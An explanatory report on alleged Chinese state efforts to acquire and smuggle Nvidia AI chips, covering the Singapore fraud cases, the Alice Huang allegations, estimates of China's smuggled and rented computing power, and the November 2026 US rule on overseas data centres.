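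Li is a Chinese citizen in his fifties. Prosecutors say that he controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life and lied to Supermicro twice in November 2023. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), he claimed to be an employee of the company and said that it would keep the servers and lease them to other firms. If the charge is right, Li used the lawful rental business as a cover story. Prosecutors allege that the servers instead went to Malaysia and then to a third destination, which they have not identified.

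The other two worked for a group of companies called Aperia. Prosecutors accuse them and a colleague, Jenny Lim, of telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would use the servers itself. Prosecutors first charged Lim in April 2026. In July they added money-laundering charges against all three and charged four companies with fraud. They allege that Wei put about S$38 million (US$30 million) of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million bungalow, which police have barred him from selling. They also brought further charges against Li, including one of running Luxuriate Your Life for a fraudulent purpose. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

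On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person in the case, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). None of the allegations has been proved. The first four accused had not entered pleas by July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported on 21 November 2026 that Li had been deeply involved in Megaspeed's activities and had taken part in major business decisions. He also had a role in other companies that traded Nvidia chips, according to the summary in *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada. The Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, and Li's lawyers declined to comment. If its sources are right, Li, who is accused of inventing a rental business to obtain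 servers, also helped to run a real one. His trial may not test that account, because the charges that named him do not mention Megaspeed and the fraud charges concern Luxuriate Your Life's dealings with Supermicro.

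## How the ministry gathers intelligence on the chip industry

Besides helping companies get chips, Chen's working team allegedly collects intelligence on the chip industry. Accounts of the 21 November report do not describe what the team learned or who received it, so any explanation of how the ministry uses this intelligence is an inference from how the chip trade works.

### What the intelligence is for

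Much of what a Chinese buyer needs is public. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its rules, and Nvidia publishes the speed of its chips. But US law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders rarely learn who received a licence or on what conditions. They don't normally see Nvidia's "no sell" list either. A buyer who learned in June 2025 that Megaspeed was on the list could have moved its orders to a company that Nvidia still trusted.

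Advance notice of a rule gives buyers time to stockpile. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's fast memory in case Washington restricted it, as Washington did that December. The companies may not have needed spies, since the press had already reported that US officials were considering the move. An intelligence service could still supply details that newspapers usually lack, such as the exact performance limit and the date it takes effect.

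Chinese chipmakers have more use for technical secrets, which they can use to find where their own designs fall short. For example, the files that the engineer Linwei Ding took from Google covered its own AI processors, its GPU systems and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, according to The Cipher Brief. That software would be especially useful to Huawei for its large clusters of weaker chips. Ding was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time, but the case did not establish any link to the ministry.

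Supply-chain intelligence could also show where foreign chipmakers depend on China. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. In December 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States, the day after Washington announced the memory restrictions. Officials planning such a ban would want to know how much gallium foreign companies had in stock and how soon they could find another supplier.

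### Business covers, researchers and unwitting sources

Business cover suits intelligence gathering in the chip trade because questions about stock, prices and delivery dates are ordinary sales enquiries. A front company can also hide the state's part in an operation. In 2021 US prosecutors charged three officers of the ministry's Hainan department and a hacker with a hacking campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018, allegedly behind a front company called Hainan Xiandun. No court has tried the four. According to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study by the Washington think tank ITIF, staff at Chinese universities allegedly helped them recruit hackers, as well as linguists who could interpret the stolen material.

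Researchers are useful sources because they routinely share their work. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in September 2026 that a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). An officer can learn from an unwitting source only what that person would share with a genuine client or colleague.

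Theft from the chip industry does not require an intelligence service. Hao Zhang and Wei Pang earned doctorates together at the University of Southern California and then joined American companies that made wireless chips. In 2020 a federal judge convicted Zhang of economic espionage for stealing designs for filters, the parts that let a phone pick out one radio signal from many. Tianjin University was the Chinese partner in the scheme. Prosecutors also charged Pang but never brought him to trial.

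China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, even if the ministry has not recruited them. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, referred to this kind of duty when asked about Alice Huang in December 2026. *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that any Chinese national must "share information with Chinese intelligence services". The legal duty applies to more than a billion people, so it is not evidence of what any one of them has done.

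Some people feel unable to refuse the ministry. The Korea Daily reports that two men whom US authorities accused of gathering information on the Navy for the ministry said after their arrest that they had not been free to refuse, though this claim could also have helped their defense.

### The reported US intelligence warning

The headline of the same Korea Daily article, published on 14 November 2026, refers to a US warning of "total mobilization" for technology theft. The article does not name a US intelligence document, and there does not appear to be a public one. Its sources are The Wall Street Journal, CNN, MI5 and a European intelligence agency, which estimates that China's two security ministries and its military intelligence together have about 600,000 personnel.

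The article garbles at least one figure. It credits the FBI with an estimate that hackers backed by the Chinese government outnumber the whole American cybersecurity workforce by at least 50 to one. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's own cyber staff by that margin. The article's closest thing to an official US position is a White House accusation from April 2026 that China had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract data from American AI systems, but that accusation is about copying AI models and has little to do with chips. The "warning" is best read as a newspaper's summary of concerns in Washington, with no more authority than the reports it draws on.

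### The Xu Yanjun case

The best evidence of how the ministry collects industrial secrets comes from the American trial of Xu Yanjun. Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu department, where he worked on aviation. One of his targets was GE Aviation, whose competitors had been unable to copy its light composite jet engine fans.

Xu approached engineers through universities. In March 2017 a GE engineer in Cincinnati, whom The New York Times called Hua, received a LinkedIn request from an official at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Hua was used to hearing from professional contacts he had never met and accepted without much thought, according to the text of the Times article on News Sniffer. The university invited him to give a talk, and he travelled to Nanjing that year. There he met Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work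 for a provincial science association. Hua's hosts paid him $3,500 for the visit.

The invitations also gave Xu's colleagues access to visiting experts' computers. Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang*, citing the Justice Department's summary, recounts that they copied the computers the experts left in their hotel rooms while out at dinner. An engineer could therefore give away company secrets without saying anything improper or knowing that he had met a spy.

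The FBI questioned Hua after he returned to the United States, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu began asking for technical information in January 2018, and Hua sent him a two-page GE document that the FBI had approved. In February Xu asked for a list of the files on Hua's work laptop, which would have let the ministry choose what it wanted. Xu also proposed a meeting in Europe, and police arrested him when he arrived in Belgium for it in April.

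Belgium extradited him in October 2018, the first time a Chinese intelligence officer had been sent to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison the following year. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024, and he went back to China in a prisoner exchange.

Xu also used people to find targets. One was Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, who bought background reports that were on sale to anyone. They covered eight people, most of them employees of American defence contractors. Ji sent the reports to China in a file labelled as exam questions. In 2022, a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government.

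These methods could also work on the chip industry, because a chip designer is as likely as an engine designer to accept an invitation to speak and may carry an equally valuable laptop. But the convictions show only that the Jiangsu department used them to target jet engines between roughly 2013 and 2018. It is an inference that Chen's team has used them to target chips. Such cases are also hard to prove. In Xu's case, prosecutors had his messages, a cooperating engineer, and Xu himself, who had travelled to a country willing to extradite him.

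### The allegations about Alice Huang

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials believed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the target of a Chinese spy plot. On 6 November it claimed that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a spy for the ministry (quoted in Slashdot, *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang*, 2026). She and Jensen Huang are not related. The ministry had allegedly recruited her to build a relationship with him and gather information on him (The Jerusalem Post, *Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by Beijing-recruited spy*). The Financial Times reported the same day that the two had been in a relationship.

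By 8 November, the Republican leaders of three House committees had asked Jensen Huang to explain his dealings with a Chinese businesswoman, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. He acknowledged an affair without naming her. On 12 November, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. The company gave no reason and made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). The timing strongly suggests that he resigned over the allegations.

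On 22 November, The New York Times reported that Alice Huang had been in touch with an MSS officer from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026, according to an excerpt in Political Wire's *U.S. Tracked Alice Huang’s Contacts with China Spy Agency* (2026). The Times also reported that US agencies had gathered evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with Chinese intelligence. US intelligence officials gave congressional staff a similar account of her contacts that month, but said they had no evidence that the ministry had told her to begin the affair, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026), which cites Newsweek.

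China calls the espionage claims "pure fabrication". Alice Huang has not responded to requests for comment, and the ministry did not answer The New York Times' questions about its chip campaign, according to Faisal.

President Trump said the Justice Department had "exonerated" Jensen Huang, and Nvidia's board soon put him back in charge, relying on the White House's assurance before its own investigation had finished (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*). Vice President JD Vance had offered to put administration officials in touch with the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Attorney General Todd Blanche was more cautious than Trump, saying on 6 December that prosecutors had no evidence of a crime by anyone at Nvidia but could learn something "tomorrow or next week".

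House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he had met Alice Huang in 2023 and that their relationship began in the second half of 2024 and ended in 2026. He denied giving her sensitive company data and said he had never believed she was a spy, but he acknowledged leaving his electronic devices with her.

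Those devices may be the most useful evidence that investigators can still examine. Xu's colleagues copied a visitor's computer in the time it took to have dinner, so leaving a phone or laptop with someone can be enough for its contents to be copied. Jensen Huang told senators that he had returned the old devices to Nvidia. When one senator asked whether the Senate could have them for a forensic examination, he replied, "I'd love to cooperate", according to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). An examination might find traces of copying, but it would be less able to rule copying out, because a careful intruder can leave little behind.

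Nvidia's board has said it found no reason to believe that anyone compromised company secrets or national security. A chief executive in Jensen Huang's position knows Nvidia's future products and which customers will get scarce chips. He has also discussed the export controls with the president, so he may hear about changes before they are public. Such intelligence would be useful to a chip-buying effort, but there is no public evidence that Alice Huang obtained any of it or passed it on.

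### What kind of source she might have been

Officials and reporters have called Alice Huang an "asset", which Tatlow explains can mean an intelligence officer under business cover, a willing recruit who takes orders, or someone whom the ministry draws in after a relationship has already begun. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who has co-written a reference book on Chinese espionage, told Tatlow that a career officer was the least likely of these. US agencies disagree about whether she was a formal operative or a civilian whom the state had co-opted, according to CNN reporting cited by The Korea Daily.

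The dates fit the ministry drawing her in later somewhat better than they fit a planned seduction. The executive said the relationship began in the second half of 2024, while the contacts that US officials describe began in the spring of 2025. The ministry may have noticed that a Chinese businesswoman was close to the head of a chip company and decided to make use of the relationship. That would also explain why officials found no order to start the affair. But the officials told Congress that the contacts dated from "at least" that spring, so there may have been earlier ones that they missed or have not disclosed.

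Her contact with an officer is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because her associates built data centres in China with state money, and someone in that business could expect to hear from the security services. The public accounts do not describe what she and the officer discussed, so readers cannot tell from them whether she was taking orders, answering questions or fending the officer off.

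Her business career also has an ordinary explanation. Nvidia's sales team appears to have introduced her to Alibaba in 2022, before she met Jensen Huang, according to Inquisitr. Alibaba became Megaspeed's most important customer. A chip seller could introduce two potential business partners without an intelligence service's help. The allegation against her concerns spying on Huang. No US official has publicly connected her with Chen's working team, and no role in the ministry's effort to acquire chips has been established.

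### The foreign-agent inquiry

On 6 December 2026, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* disclosed an inquiry separate from the existing export-control inquiry. The FBI is examining whether Huang broke the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do certain kinds of work for foreign interests in the United States to register. It is also considering Section 951, the law under which the jury convicted Ji, which forbids acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. As of 6 December, prosecutors had not charged Huang with any crime.

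Either charge would be hard to prove from what is publicly known. Section 951 applies to someone who agrees to operate inside the United States under a foreign government's direction or control. A person who never knew they were working for the ministry would not have agreed to that. Neither buying chips in Singapore nor meeting Jensen Huang in Taipei counts as acting inside the United States, though the FBI may know of conduct in the United States that the press does not. CBS could not determine the scope of the inquiry or whether it concerns her alleged contacts with Chinese intelligence.

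Senior US officials have been more careful in public than the unnamed officials quoted in November. Ratcliffe said on 5 December that the CIA had identified national security concerns about her and passed the case to domestic law enforcement, but he did not call her a spy. Blanche said the next day, "I don't even know that she is a spy." The two positions are compatible, because intelligence officers can base a judgement on intercepted messages and informants that prosecutors may never be able to use. But Blanche, whose department oversees the FBI's inquiry, also warned against assuming that she is a spy.

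Her whereabouts are unconfirmed. According to *Where is Alice Huang?* (Gooding, 2026), Bloomberg reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that she was in Beijing and that Chinese security officials knew it. Dennis Wilder, who once handled China policy at the White House, told Newsweek that the Chinese authorities were keeping her incommunicado. If she is in Beijing, she may not be free to give her side of the story, and American prosecutors would have little chance of trying her, since China does not extradite its own citizens. They could try Xu only because he left China.

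## How much computing power China gets this way

Smuggled and rented chips probably provide almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that 24 per cent came from chips rented abroad and 22 per cent from smuggled ones, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) also puts their combined share at "almost half". No estimate separates chips that the Ministry of State Security may have helped to obtain from those that traders moved without its help.

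Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. An H20 therefore counts as 0.15 H100s and a B200, from the Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory speed, so it understates the H20's value.

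### Estimates of smuggling

IFP expects Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If 22 per cent of those are smuggled, as it estimates, that would be about a million, though IFP gives no range for the figure.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which explains its method in much more detail, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two calculations.

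One estimate, by Epoch AI, starts with allegations in court cases and press investigations that a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduces that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. That fraction is a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The final estimate is about 530,000.

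The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which brought the total for the two years to about 700,000.

The two results are close, but the evidence for both is weak. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in the list of allegations, and Megaspeed's share is disputed. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in 2025, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had imported, and Epoch AI's list includes the other 50,000. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that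 Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives a lower estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Supermicro indictment alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. That figure probably comes from either ChinaTalk or Epoch AI, whose count of actual chips is 466,000.

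Even the agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is weaker support than it looks, because both drew on CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security. ChinaTalk used its total for 2024, and Epoch AI used its assumptions about sellers. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, where sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The study called that data patchy and likely unreliable.

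Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because China does not ban the trade in these chips, so a smuggler has less reason to deceive Chinese customs than Malaysian customs. There are also innocent explanations. For example, Chinese statistics record where goods were made, so a Malaysian server shipped through Singapore could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's.

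### Estimates of rented chips

Rented computing power is even harder to measure, because no chips cross a border and cloud companies rarely name their customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

IFP expected Chinese companies to be renting about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later, if the trends before the new US rule had continued. ChinaTalk had also estimated about a million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known projects, such as a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in southern Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for projects it had missed.

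*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King took the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip designers had sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted those that nobody could rent or that American AI labs were already using. The upper figure therefore includes all the computing power on the world rental market, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

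In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new US licences by November 2026, so this one contract covers nearly as much computing power as all of them combined.

### From dollars to chips in the Supermicro case

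Prosecutors usually give the value of smuggled goods in dollars. In the Supermicro case, they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China in a few weeks of 2025. Estimating the number of chips from that figure requires a price per server and an assumption about which chips the servers contained.

Epoch AI values the 5,600 H100-class chips in Li Ming's case at $140 million, or $200,000 per eight-chip server. In the Supermicro case, it assumes that half the chips were B200s and counts about 80,000 chips in $2.5 billion worth of servers, or $250,000 per eight-chip server. Together these figures imply a price of about $300,000 for a server with eight B200s.

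| | All H100s or H200s | Half B200s | All B200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per server | $200,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Servers for $510 million | 2,550 | 2,040 | 1,700 |
| Chips | 20,400 | 16,320 | 13,600 |
| H100-equivalents | 20,400 | 28,600 | 34,000 |
| Share of China's 2.8 million | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The choice of chip is a smaller source of error than the price, because $510 million buys fewer servers if they hold B200s, but each chip is faster. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth about $13 million, or $180,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), though those servers may not have held eight chips each. Buyers inside China pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If prosecutors had used Chinese prices, the number of chips would be a third to a half lower.

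The last row uses ChinaTalk's estimate of the total computing power available to Chinese companies, 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The alleged shipments come to between 0.4 and 1.9 per cent of that total.

The middle estimate of 16,320 chips is almost exactly the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but only about 8 per cent of what xAI had in Memphis by mid-2025. A few weeks of alleged smuggling could therefore equip one serious AI lab while barely changing China's total.

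If all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, they would amount to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of China's supply. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did. The servers' power requirements give this assumption some support. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and Grunewald points out that so many servers would need over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred. However, only the $510 million worth of servers is specifically alleged to have been delivered to China, and no trial has tested that figure.

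At $250,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade figures would correspond to about 102,000 chips. Some of those could be the same chips as in the Supermicro case, so adding the two numbers could count them twice.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk provides the fullest breakdown, although it covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
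| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |

Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at a third of China's computing power, twice the share in this table. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of China's total. If ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips is added, the share represented by Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 falls to about 22 per cent, the same as IFP's.

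Legal purchases are the best-documented category. Nearly half of the computing power China bought legally came from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025. The newer H200 licences have added little so far. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that the rules would allow sales of about 890,000 H200s, more than twenty times the number Grunewald thinks have arrived.

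The figure for Chinese-made chips is probably too high, because it assumes the chips run at the speeds their manufacturers state. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so a third of China's supply is still a small amount by world standards.

Rented chips seem to be useful for training large models. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Southeast Asian sites to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for this because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but the heavy traffic stays inside the data centre.

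There are two rough checks on the total. ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI services seem to need, and also came to 2.8 million, though its author warned that the agreement might be luck. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China.

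The most recent estimate, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), is that ending smuggling, unregulated rentals and H200 licences would widen the American lead in computing power in 2027 from six times China's total to twelve. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese firms would lose about half of the computing power they would otherwise have.

### The chips behind Kimi and DeepSeek

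Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. A press report in August said Moonshot had used about 20,000 Nvidia chips obtained through Alibaba. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used for the main training run, what type they were, or how much text it trained the model on. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese analysis of the company's technical report, guesses that Moonshot had access to several thousand chips of the H100's generation.

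By a rough calculation, either number could be right. K3 has 2.78 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on, the run would have taken around 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, half of Llama's total. At the efficiency Meta achieved, 20,000 H100s would finish in four weeks and 5,000 in less than four months. Experiments and later rounds of training would add to this.

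The August report also does not establish whether the chips were legal. Alibaba rents capacity from Megaspeed in Southeast Asia, which US rules allowed, and it bought Nvidia chips in China when that was lawful. However, according to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, got them from an arm of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. According to 정, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign data centres, which suggests that it depends on them.

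DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, has been more open about its early models. According to its technical report, it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. IFP attributes V3 and the later R1 mainly to H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had sold legally in China. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also invested roughly $180 million in two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies then had as many chips as High-Flyer, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

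The smuggling allegations against DeepSeek mostly concern the period after V3. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the account far-fetched. Neither allegation contradicts DeepSeek's description of V3, and there is no public record of a shipment to support either one.

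### The gap between Chinese and American models

China's best models are only months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December 2026. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it may grow to nine.

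A country can train one excellent model with a small part of its computing power, so a three-month gap does not prove that huge numbers of chips are getting through. In May 2025 RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States at 77 per cent of world computing capacity and China at 12 per cent. Both countries divide their capacity between research, training and serving users, so a Chinese lab can match an American training run while China as a whole has far less left for everything else.

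Better methods also make up for missing chips. According to the analysis of K3, its design makes training nearly 2.5 times as efficient. Losing every smuggled chip would be a much smaller change, cutting China's computing power by 22 per cent on IFP's figures. The loss could be far more serious for a lab that relied on those chips. Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, which saves research and computing power.

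The gap between Chinese and American models would look the same whether a Chinese lab had smuggled its chips, rented them in Malaysia or bought them legally in 2023. It also covers only publicly available models, and the leading American labs have stronger ones they have not released. If Chinese companies lost their smuggled and rented chips, their services might slow down and their new models might come out less often well before their benchmark scores changed much.

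## The US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres

Before November 2026, US law put almost no limit on how many American AI chips a Chinese company could rent abroad. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply Chinese companies on a large scale. The rule also adds five countries to those where advanced chips need a licence, makes it harder for chip factories to show that a design is not controlled, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment.

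### Announcement and starting dates

BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the rule for public inspection the next day, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 19 November. The New York Times had first reported the alleged spy plot against Jensen Huang three weeks earlier, and he had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. The 21 November report on the ministry's chip effort came too late to prompt the rule, but the officials who drafted the rule may have seen some of the same intelligence.

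The Nvidia scandal probably affected when the rule came out more than what it contains. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That is right about the timing, but the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was already completing the text and that releasing it could help answer criticism. The rule also amends ten parts of the export regulations, and officials could hardly have drafted those changes from nothing in the eighteen days after the first Times report.

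The rule has applied since 19 November to everyone except data centres that were already providing a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies before publication. Those data centres have 90 days, and can apparently carry on while they seek a licence. An operator that takes on a large new Chinese customer had to comply from 19 November, even if it already owns the chips. Inquisitr reports that the rule takes effect in 90 days, which is wrong for most of it.

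| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect for new shipments and new large rentals |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for some shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Operators that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale must have a licence |

Operators must obtain a licence by the February deadline, not just apply for one. US agencies normally have up to 90 days to decide on an application, and that period can be paused while they wait for more information. An operator that applied in December could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

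### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips that Chinese companies can use. BIS uses the same measure for single chips. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or about 95 standard servers, to exceed the threshold. A B200 scores around 36,000, so 334 are enough. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider is about 45 times the threshold, and it is not exempt even though Japan is a close American ally.

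The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, but not for how long. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 on 757 H100s would take about four years, which is too long to be practical. But a lab that stayed below the threshold could repeat DeepSeek's two-month training run for V3 in five or six months. The rule therefore makes it hard to train the largest models at a single site without a licence, but training smaller ones is still feasible.

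Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting the chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether chips serving different customers are added together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes computing power provided to "an entity" based in a restricted country. Morrison Foerster refer to "companies" and advise operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

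The rule treats a customer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. The same test applies to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. A summary published with *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly places the data centres themselves in those countries. Using headquarters instead of the place of incorporation makes sense because Alibaba, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou.

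BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees next. BIS believes these systems do not pose the same threat as advanced AI models, which could help a government develop weapons, spy on foreign networks or spread disinformation. The exemption is valuable to Chinese technology companies, since several of the largest make much of their money from such systems.

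### How BIS can regulate a rental

BIS told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover computing power supplied over a network. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. For example, the rule does not cover rentals below the threshold.

The rule gets round the old opinions by regulating the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to ship them if it knows they are going to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. For chips already abroad, BIS can use its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's use as well as a change of owner. Suppose an operator in Malaysia has been training models for a Korean bank and now wants to assign the same servers to a lab in Beijing. The servers stay in Malaysia, but their use changes, so the operator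 needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. Under the rule, data centres, chip factories and exporters should also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries.

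The foreign direct product rule gives the US jurisdiction over a Malaysian company's Taiwanese-made servers, and BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope. US law normally ignores controlled American parts when they make up a small enough share of a foreign product's value. That allowance does not apply here, so the chips remain controlled even inside a foreign-made server.

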